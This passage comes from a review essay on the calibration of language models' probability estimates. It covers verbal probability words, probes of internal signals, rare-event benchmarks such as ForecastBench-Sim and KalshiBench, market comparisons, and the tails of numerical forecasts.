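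Other answers from language models limit how strong the pull can be. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), three models estimated the chance that statements about everyday scenes were true. Between 25% and 42% of their answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. The Sampler can't produce such answers with N = 10 and β = 1, but it can with a weaker prior or a larger sample, so they don't refute it. They do suggest that the example of 9% for a 1% event greatly overstates the effect for many questions.

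The evidence for the Sampler is modest. Zhu and Griffiths found that when they asked the same question five times, the answers varied most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as the Sampler predicts. But they acknowledge that their results fit a rival theory equally well, in which people misread some of the cases they recall and add no prior. They also don't show that a language model draws samples. They argue that next-token prediction resembles Bayesian inference under several assumptions, including that the model faithfully states its underlying probability. Their results therefore can't show whether the error arises in the judgment or in stating it as a number.

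Newer models are probably more coherent. Jhang cites a 2026 experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues that tested how often people and GPT-5 rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which can never be correct. GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%. But coherent answers can still be wrong. For example, a model could overstate the probabilities of two rare events, and of either one happening, by a factor of ten and still satisfy the identity above.

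### Asking for several estimates

Another approach is to ask the model for several estimates, each weighted by how likely it is to be right, and take the weighted average. In the birdwatching example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10). The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as its single answer of 2%.

Averaging percentages tends to raise the lowest probabilities. If one estimate is 5% and has a weight of 0.10, it contributes half a percentage point, so the average can't fall below 0.5% even if every other estimate is zero. Near 100%, averaging tends to lower probabilities for the same reason.

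In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang tested 15 configurations (models at particular settings) on short scenes, each with a statement that might be true. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers that were either 5% or lower or 95% or higher in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The share fell from 30% to 4% in Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 14% in GPT-6.1 Sol.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of these statements, so the result doesn't show that calibration improved. Averaging may have corrected single answers that were too extreme, or compressed ones that were right. Jhang also tested how the answers respond to evidence by adding a sentence that should make the statement more or less likely. Qwen3-8B's single answers moved 18.6 percentage points in the right direction on average, but its averaged answers moved only 10.7. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model,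 the movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while in GPT-6.1 Sol it fell by only 2.5 points. For small models, then, at least some of the drop in extreme answers comes with a weaker response to evidence.

The results are clearer on problems with known answers, on which Jhang compared four ways of answering in four models. Some problems gave a starting probability and the reliability of new evidence. Others gave the success rates of two groups, or the corresponding failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

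| How the model answered | New evidence | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Using several weighted estimates doubled the error on the evidence problems but reduced it on the two-group problems. On the two-group problems, the models' answers still differed by 4 points depending on whether the problem gave success or failure rates, down from 9 points with a single estimate. Working through the arithmetic removed this bias.

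The extra error arose because the models produced worse estimates when asked for weights. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so the averaging rule was not the cause.

In another of Jhang's tests, the prompt told a model that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further below 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer to it. So the method can make answers less extreme when they should be extreme, but its effect differs between models.

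### Words such as "unlikely"

Models often describe a chance in words, and a reader then has to guess the number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100.

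Between those fixed points, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models' numbers for opposite words also came closer to adding up to 100%. "Likely" and "unlikely" totaled about 96% for the models and 85% for people. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the upward shift was about two percentage points larger for negative words, but the difference was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

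If a model uses these words the same way when it writes, a reader will take "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance than the number the model assigns to the word. A model could therefore give too high a number for a rare event, yet lead the reader to estimate too low a probability when it describes the event in words.

Petridis and colleagues tested whether models use probability words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 points. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 25, and four small models did worse. An error of 4.5 points is small for most purposes but too large to tell 1% from 0.1%. The researchers also drew the numbers evenly from 0 to 100, so only one or two in thirty would be below 5.

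When a model converts someone else's words, such as an expert's "unlikely", into a percentage, its own view of the claim can affect the number. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem et al., 2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Seven of the models matched the typical human answers better than individual people did. But when the sentences concerned simple facts, the six best-matching models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker had used the same words to express uncertainty. The difference was much smaller for people.

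### Internal signals and stated forecasts

If the error enters only when a model writes its answer, a better estimate should be available inside the model. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecast would be correct. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had tuned to forecast news events.

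The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and much too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 93% confidence were correct 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were correct 44% of the time.

However, the probe was no better at telling correct forecasts from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the correct forecast higher 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the stated confidence. The stated numbers thus carried about as much information as the probe's, but on a badly stretched scale. This looks like an error of expression, but the probe had the advantage of a scale fitted to thousands of past outcomes. Anyone with the same outcomes could relabel a stated 93% as 70% and correct much of the error without looking inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues compared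 stated confidence corrected in this way with a probe in mathematics, using a model whose training had already rewarded calibration. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

Results from two general-purpose models are better evidence that information is lost when a model writes its confidence as a number. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked a correct forecast above a wrong one 78% of the time, while the stated confidence did so only 69% of the time. Adjusting the stated numbers without changing their order could not close that gap. The probe's advantage remained when the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe also ranked forecasts better overall, but the difference was no longer clear after a similar check. Even a better ranking doesn't prove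 that the model has a more accurate estimate than the one it states. The probe may combine signs of a hard question, such as its topic, that don't affect the model's own forecast.

Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities fairly reflect the beliefs behind their decisions, which also counts against treating the written number as a mere distortion. The evidence so far supports errors both in forming the judgment and in stating it as a number. Round numbers and answer-format effects arise in the second stage, since the same model gives different numbers when only the format changes. Eternis-Forecaster's confidence could be wrong at either stage, because a probe fitted to outcomes would correct it in both cases.

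None of these experiments settles the question for rare events. The probes estimated whether the model's own answer was correct, and the main comparison used only ten wide bins. Training a probe for rare events would also take far more data. Sarfati and colleagues trained their GLM probes on 3,945 questions. If every question had been about an event with a 1% chance, only about 39 of the events would have happened, and about four if the chance had been 0.1%.

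## Forecasts of rare yes-or-no events

ForecastBench-Sim is the most direct test so far of how language models forecast rare events. Lee and colleagues replayed simulated worlds to estimate the true probabilities, and all 24 models they tested gave rare events probabilities that were too high on average. Studies of real events disagree. Models were more cautious than prediction markets in one study and badly overconfident in another. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose and grouped its questions.

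### Cities and civilizations replayed a thousand times

The main rare-event test uses Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. Lee and colleagues ran 15 of its built-in cities without a player, paused each one at game years 20 and 30, and ran 1,000 continuations from each pause. The models read a report on the city's current state, history and past disasters, then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, from 3 to 10 game years ahead. Each model answered 3,000 questions in total, of which 940 had a true probability above 0% and at most 5%.

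A second test used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, fight and build. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and ran 1,000 continuations of each to turn 210. They chose 300 questions about rare events, such as whether a civilization would split in a civil war.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions | 940 | 300 |
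| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant forecast of 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The constant forecast of 5% has an unfair advantage, since choosing it requires knowing that no event in the set was likelier than 5%. A fairer comparison is the base rate, which for each question is the average probability of matching questions in the other cities or games.

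In the city simulator, more capable models tended to overstate the probability of rare events less. The correlation between a model's average forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68. The relationship is loose, however. Claude Fable ranked highest on the index, but GPT-5.5 had the lowest excess log score, at 0.048 bits per question compared with Claude Fable's 0.084. Qwen3.5-Flash's was much higher, at 0.599.

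As a rough guide to the size of the error, a 5% forecast for an event with a true probability of 1.5% corresponds to a slope of 0.70 in log odds, and a 30% forecast for the same event corresponds to a slope of 0.20. But we can't tell from these questions alone whether the models pull forecasts towards 50% or lean towards "yes".

The strategy game helps with this because it also includes 50 questions about nearly certain events, with an average true probability of 98%. The models' forecasts for these were much too low, and a constant forecast of 50% would have beaten every model. The best model's error was as large as if it had given each event about 47%, and the worst model's as if it had given each about 17%. A lean towards "yes" alone can't explain these errors, and neither can shrinking forecasts towards 50%, since that would have left them above 50%.

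The models' forecasts were only weakly correlated (0.19) with the true probabilities across questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Events with a true probability of about 9% received an average forecast of 26%, and events with a true probability of about 91% received 38%. In effect, the models gave most questions a probability of around 30%, far too high for rare events and far too low for likely ones.

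The models that did best on the game's rare events had the lowest forecasts overall. Models with low average forecasts for rare events also had low average forecasts for mid-range events (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94), and they tended to do worse on the mid-range events. It is therefore hard to credit the best scores on rare events to skill, since a model can earn a good score on them by giving every event a low probability.

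The size of the overestimate depended on the kind of event. Questions about rare civil wars had an average loss of 0.057 bits, while questions about which form of government a civilization would have on a given turn had an average loss of 0.624 bits. For an event with a true probability of 2%, those losses correspond to forecasts of about 9% and 41%. A fixed bias in handling small probabilities would distort both kinds of forecast about equally, so the difference fits better with a pull towards a default probability that depends on the question. A civil war sounds unlikely whatever the state of the game, but "monarchy on turn 150" doesn't, even when its probability is only 2%.

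### How much of the overestimate is bias

Because Lee and colleagues chose the rare-event questions by their true probability, random error alone would produce some overestimation.

The models also had less information than the simulator. The true probabilities depend on the complete saved state of the game, but the models received only a written summary, which did not include a map in the strategy game. Suppose the summary fits ten situations equally well, and an event has a 1% chance in nine of them and a 51% chance in the tenth. The best possible forecast from the summary is 6%. That is six times too high in the nine situations that end up in the rare-event set, and 45 percentage points too low in the tenth.

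The base rate gives an idea of how large this effect is. It involves no hedging, yet it averaged 17% on the strategy game's rare events, compared with 21% for the models and a true average of 2%. Most of the models' overestimate in the strategy game is therefore about what one would expect from an unbiased method that can't tell these events apart from likelier ones of the same type.

The city simulator provides somewhat better evidence of a real upward bias, though it isn't conclusive. On its mid-range questions, some models were too high on average and others too low. If a model was right on average on those questions but 7 percentage points too high on the 940 rare events, it would have to be at least 26 points too low on the 251 events with a true probability of 95% or more to be right on average over all 3,000 questions. The remaining 826 questions can't offset the error, because those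 events never happened in any replay and no forecast can be too low for them. An error of 26 points on nearly certain events would be very large, but the errors in the strategy game were larger.

Ignorance of the game's rules is a less likely cause. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Among models of similar general capability, those that scored higher on this test made better forecasts of mid-range events (a partial correlation of 0.59), but scores were only weakly related to forecasts of rare events (0.12). This evidence is only suggestive, because the test rewarded models for admitting ignorance as well as for knowledge.

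The results may also understate how well current models do in normal use. The researchers set each model to its lowest level of reasoning wherever they could, and put 50 questions in one prompt. A model that reasoned at length about a single event might work out the rate of past disasters from the report and use it. But the test can't measure the smallest probabilities. With 1,000 replays, the lowest measurable value above zero is 0.1%, and an event that never occurred could still have a true probability of up to about 0.3%.

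### Asking about one event at a time

The size of the overestimate varied considerably with the number of questions in a prompt. Lee and colleagues gave eight of the models questions about five of the cities, with between 1 and 100 questions per prompt. Forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50, the number used in the main test. The correlation between the forecasts and the true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, so the models remained about equally good at telling likelier events from less likely ones. The number of questions mostly changed the general level of their forecasts.

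Part of the effect came from the example answers in the prompt, which were 0.65 and 0.03. When GPT-5 Mini received a single question, it answered exactly 0.65 almost a quarter of the time, compared with 2% when it received two. Without the answers of 0.65, the average loss on single questions falls from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, still well above the 0.139 bits for pairs of questions. Perhaps a list of possible disasters makes it easier to see that they can't all be likely, though nobody has tested this.

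Grouping questions does not make models better forecasters in general. In the strategy game, it cut the average loss on rare events from 0.556 to 0.332 bits but made forecasts of mid-range and nearly certain events worse. On 231 mid-range questions that the models answered both ways, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, while the true average was 49%. This looks like a shift towards "no", which helps on rare events and hurts on likely ones. (The two runs were 11 days apart, and the requests for two of the models went to different hosting companies, so grouping may not be the only cause.)

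A figure such as "five times too high" therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt. Asking a chatbot about one worrying possibility is closer to the single-question condition, in which the overestimate was about twice as large as in the main setup.

### Caution beside market prices

Prophet Arena tests models on real events from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them sports events. Each prompt included news articles found by a search model, as well as the latest market prices. The paper left out forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved, when the market reacts to breaking news faster than the models can.

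With this help, the better models were well calibrated overall. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had expected calibration errors of about 0.04, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated model, often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and was almost always right when it did. Weaker models had errors of up to 0.2.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the forecasts against market prices and found that the forecasts were usually less extreme. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave forecasts close to 100%, even when the market was nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the prices more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave forecasts slightly above prices of around 50% or 60%, but stayed below prices near 100%. The researchers attribute the caution to the news articles, but they don't plot forecasts made without the articles, so the cause could equally be a general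 tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

These plots contain only markets that resolved to "yes", which affects the two ends of the scale differently. If a model has information that the price doesn't reflect, its forecasts at a given price will tend to be higher for events that happen. Selecting only those events therefore makes forecasts at high prices look bolder than they are, so the caution seen there is probably real. At low prices, the same selection exaggerates any tendency to forecast above the market. It also excludes nearly all of the relevant cases, because 97 out of 100 contracts at 3 cents resolve to "no" if they are fairly priced.

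A model that is more cautious than the market isn't necessarily wrong, because the market's prices may be inaccurate. However, the results of Bürgi and colleagues suggest that Kalshi's favorites win slightly more often than their prices imply. If so, a model that is given a price of 97 cents and answers 90% has moved in the wrong direction. But the models' lower calibration error suggests that departing from the prices did little harm overall and may have helped. The published errors are averages over the whole scale, so they can't show whether this holds for prices near 0 or 100 cents.

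### Overconfidence on KalshiBench

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) reported a very different result for the same market. The benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Five models had calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.40, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes".

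The conditions were harder than in Prophet Arena because the prompt contained the question and its resolution rules but no news or prices. Sports made up 28% of the questions, politics 18% and entertainment 16%. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so the events as a group were not rare.

The largest errors, however, probably come from a misunderstanding about what the numbers mean. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". But it also said that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in one's own answer. A model that answers "no" and writes 90 could therefore be 90% sure of "no", but Nel counts this as a 90% forecast of "yes".

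Readers can use the published results to check how often this happened. If a model follows the definition, it should answer "no" about as often as it gives a forecast below 50%.

| Model | "No" answers | Forecasts below 50% | Calibration error | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
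| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one forecast below 50%, so it was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". If so, its calibration error of 0.395 is meaningless. This also undermines the paper's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which rests mainly on GPT-5.2. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek seem to have mixed the two readings, and only Claude mostly followed the definition.

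The average confidence in the table is the same under either reading, because it counts a 20% forecast as 80% confidence in "no". It exceeds accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for Claude, 9 for DeepSeek, 12 for Kimi, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. All five models were therefore overconfident on average, but by much less than the headline figures indicate.

The low forecasts on KalshiBench are also informative, because a model that answers "no" and writes 5 almost certainly means that the event has a 5% chance of happening. Claude gave 36 forecasts below 10%, with an average of 5.4%, and seven of those events happened. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been less than 1%. Claude, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek together gave 157 such forecasts, which averaged 4.5%, and the events happened in 29% of cases. Many of these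 forecasts concern the same questions, so they amount to far fewer than 157 independent tests, but the error is still too large to be due to chance.

### News as a possible remedy

If the models were overconfident because they had no news, giving them some should reduce the overconfidence. Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* on 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six subjects. They asked four models each question both without news and with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created.

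With news, GPT-5's calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.14 in finance and from 0.17 to 0.12 in politics, but it rose from 0.09 to 0.16 in geopolitics and from 0.23 to 0.30 in technology. Averaged over the six subjects, it barely changed. Each subject had only 25 questions, so much of the change within subjects could be noise. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected error of about 0.15 if it gave five forecasts each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

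The numbers are ambiguous in the same way as those from KalshiBench, because the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 without specifying what the confidence referred to. In geopolitics, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, its Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34, since each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether news improves calibration.

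One of its examples shows how news can inflate the probability of an unlikely event. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered "no" with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered "yes" with 0.65 confidence, but the tariffs did not happen. Journalists write more about dramatic possibilities than about the chance that nothing will change, so a news search on a rare event may return a sample biased in much the same way as pretraining text.

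### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament results suggest that the best systems are now good forecasters overall, which limits how severe their calibration errors can be on ordinary questions. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

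The results of the 2026 contest are compatible with hedging by the AI team. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, multiplied by 100. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 5% scores about 4 points worse than one who said 1%. If it does happen, the forecaster who said 5% scores 161 points better. A more cautious team would therefore often lose by small margins and occasionally win by large ones. However, other differences between the teams could produce the same pattern, and about a third of the questions were not yes-or-no questions.

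Metaculus also runs its own set of models with a standard prompt. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This probably lowers the models' forecasts for many rare events, a correction that is missing when a user asks a plain question.

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark of real questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar impression. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that Cassi, a company whose system tied for second place, does not adjust its forecasts for calibration because it finds current models' forecasts broadly well calibrated. At the time, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, led the best models by 0.017 in Brier score. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis in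 which the institute concludes that models are probably on par with superforecasters.

However, a good average Brier score is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, because errors on those events barely change the score. A system could give 5% to every event with a true probability of 1% and still rank near the top, because its score on those events would worsen by only about a tenth of the gap between the superforecasters and the models.

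### Why the studies disagree

Models look too cautious in some of these studies and overconfident in others. The models' age doesn't explain the difference. The models in Prophet Arena, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are older than several of those in KalshiBench, but they appeared much better calibrated. In the city simulator, more capable models seem to overestimate rare events less, but all 24 models took the same test, so this result doesn't show whether capability explains the differences between studies.

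The information in the prompt explains more. A model that sees a market price can come close to a good forecast by copying it, and Yang and colleagues found that models given only prices did almost as well as models given prices and news. Their good calibration in Prophet Arena therefore comes partly from the market prices. The models on KalshiBench had neither prices nor news, but missing information does not by itself cause overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster who knows less gives fewer extreme forecasts, and a model whose knowledge ends in April should seldom be 95% sure of what will happen in November. The models on KalshiBench were overconfident because they did not allow enough for what they didn't know.

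The mix of questions also affects whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low, even when the model behaves in the same way. A model with little information might give 10% to every event that sounds unlikely. If the questions were chosen because their true probability is at most 5%, all of these forecasts are too high. If 40% of the answers in the set are "yes", events that sound unlikely will often be fairly likely, and the same forecasts can be too low on average.

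The most important difference between the studies is how they group cases. ForecastBench-Sim groups events by their true probability and finds that forecasts for rare events are too high. KalshiBench groups events by forecast and finds that those with low forecasts happen more often than predicted. Random error alone can produce both results from the same judgments, as Erev and colleagues showed for people.

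The strategy game provides direct evidence that this happens with language models. On its mid-range questions, the same models appear extremely cautious when events are grouped by true probability and overconfident when they are grouped by forecast. Events with true probabilities near 91% received an average forecast of only 38%, but events given a forecast of at least 90% had an average true probability of 70%. Events given a forecast below 10% had an average true probability of 44%, though this figure exaggerates the problem because the mid-range set excludes all events with a true probability of 5% or less, for which a low forecast would have been right.

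The two findings can both be true because models' forecasts contain a good deal of error unrelated to the event, and models don't shrink their forecasts enough to allow for it. Forecasts are usually too high for events that really are rare, but when a model with little information gives an event a very low probability, the event is often more likely than that. It is uncertain whether models also have an upward bias for rare events, beyond what noise and missing information produce. The results from varying the number of questions per prompt suggest that they do in some conditions, since forecasts rose while the models' ability to rank events stayed about the same.

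### Whether this is a favorite-longshot bias

The evidence doesn't support calling the overestimation in ForecastBench-Sim a favorite-longshot bias, though it resembles one. Betting studies group events by price, so if a language model had the same bias, events it forecast at 5% would happen less than 5% of the time. KalshiBench shows the reverse, and o3 was close to calibrated at both ends of the scale in Prophet Arena. ForecastBench-Sim can't show the bias in its rare-event results, because it groups events by their true probability.

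Love of risk and market structure can't explain a model's stated probability, so the name would also wrongly suggest a shared cause. Models don't overstate the chances of every kind of unlikely outcome. In numerical forecasts from the same simulations, they assigned too little probability to very high values.

A proper test of the comparison with longshots at the racetrack could use Lee and colleagues' data. It would group all 3,000 questions about the simulated cities by forecast, including those about events that never happened. The comparison would be justified if events that models put at 5% had an average true probability of 2%.

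## The tails of numerical forecasts

Many forecasts concern quantities, such as the number of measles cases in 20 weeks' time. A forecaster can express uncertainty with percentiles, also called quantiles. The outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th percentile, so about one outcome in ten should exceed it if the forecaster is calibrated. Two percentiles form an interval, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The range from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile is a 99% interval, and a forecaster who gives one is assigning a 1% probability to an outcome outside it. If 35% of outcomes fall outside, the forecaster has understated that probability by a factor of 35.

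A single mistake can make a forecaster give named rare events too much probability, as models did in the simulated worlds, and also give intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the best possible forecast of next month's cases in a town is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster's central estimate misses the middle of that curve by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. Unaware of this error, the forecaster still assumes a standard deviation of 10. The 99% intervals then extend 26 cases either side of the estimate and contain the outcome only 75% of the time. For a threshold that cases have a 1% chance of exceeding, the same forecaster gives an average probability of 15%, because the estimate is sometimes close to the threshold or above it.

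### Intervals in powers of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested language models' confidence intervals on FermiEval, a set of 1,000 rough-estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). Each answer is a whole power of ten. They mainly tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the models for an interval between two whole powers of ten at a confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time.

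Coverage stayed about the same whatever level the prompt asked for. The table shows this for GPT-4o-mini.

| Level requested | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, intervals from token probabilities | Tunnel theory, β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

For the third column, the researchers read the probability that the model gave each whole number as its answer, then built an interval by adding numbers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reached the requested level. These intervals did much better, so the model's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the intervals it wrote. But the 99% intervals built this way still missed ten times as often as they should have.

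The misses were also large. Epstein and colleagues scored each interval by its width plus a penalty for missing. At the 99% level, the penalty is 200 points for every power of ten between the interval and the answer. GPT-4o-mini's average score of 238 implies that its misses were off by more than three powers of ten on average, though a few enormous misses may account for much of that average. Some contest answers are probably wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain a coverage of 65%.

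The researchers explain the flat coverage with a "perception tunnel". They assume that the model infers a sound distribution for the answer, but in each query uses only a randomly placed slice of it, containing a share β of the probability, as if it were the whole distribution. An interval at level c then has coverage β·c, which gives the last column of the table. The theory also implies that asking many times and taking the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends would remedy the problem.

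A simpler explanation fits the flat coverage equally well. A model might write an interval of a customary width, such as three powers of ten, whatever confidence level the prompt requests. Repeated queries could help distinguish these explanations, because the tunnel theory predicts that the intervals will vary a lot between runs. The main results don't test this prediction.

Conformal prediction, a general method for adjusting intervals, corrects coverage without showing why the intervals were wrong. Epstein and colleagues took 500 questions with known answers and measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer lay inside. For the 99% level, they took the fifth-largest distance and widened every interval by that amount at both ends. If new questions resemble the first 500, the widened intervals will contain at least 99% of the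 answers on average, whatever is wrong with the model. In the test, coverage came close to the requested levels, and the average score at 99% improved by 59%.

The guarantee holds only on average, since the method widens the intervals for easy and hard questions equally. The correction also depends on very few cases in the tail. With 500 questions, the correction for a 99.8% interval comes from the single worst miss, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999 questions.

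### Growth that may break

The models in FermiEval were small. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models handle tails worse when a series grows faster and faster and may then break from that trend. The study tested up to 30 models, most of them between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6 in capability, and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of future values.

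Merrill and colleagues' clearest experiment used 50 simulated epidemics. The models received 60 days of accelerating growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. At some point after the 60 days, a public health measure cut transmission, and cases later fell. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control where the series grew linearly before the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61. It was also positive when the drop was permanent, so a break in the trend alone doesn't make more capable models less accurate. They did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, where following the trend would have been right.

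The forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole distribution in the units of the quantity. Pinball loss, which scores one percentile at a time, showed which percentile was responsible for the error. For a 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. At long horizons, more capable models had less accurate 90th percentiles because they raised them to follow the trend. The accuracy of the 10th percentiles hardly depended on capability.

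The penalty for extrapolating an accelerating trend has no upper limit. If cases fall to 100, a forecast with a 90th percentile of 1,000 is penalized 90 points, but one with a 90th percentile of ten million is penalized about a million. Sometimes the whole forecast was far too high, not just its upper end. Given Brazilian price data from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but then followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

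The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, US house prices before the crash and 12 hyperinflations. But Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the trend had broken. Testing only on broken trends penalizes any forecaster who gave substantial probability to continued growth.

Their measles data are better in this respect because the researchers did not select seasons for a severe outbreak or a sharp fall. The data cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Still, each series started in the late-summer trough and continued past the peak, so nearly all would contain a rise and a fall.

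A few very large errors also strongly influenced the measles result. Three versions of Mistral Large, which rank low on capability, had average errors of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 had average errors above 100,000. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which is not clearly different from zero.

The lack of labels also matters for the disease data. When a sentence in the prompt said that the numbers described a communicable disease, the 20-week correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough usable answers. Naming the domain made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the episodes.

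### Size and tuning in Llama models

Models that differ in capability usually also differ in training. To separate the effect of size from that of tuning, Merrill and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They gave each model 60 numbers without instructions and sampled ten continuations. The table shows the median CRPS 210 steps ahead, over 100 series of each kind.

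| Series and model size | Base | Tuned | Series where tuning raised the error at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight line, 70 billion | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight line, 405 billion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

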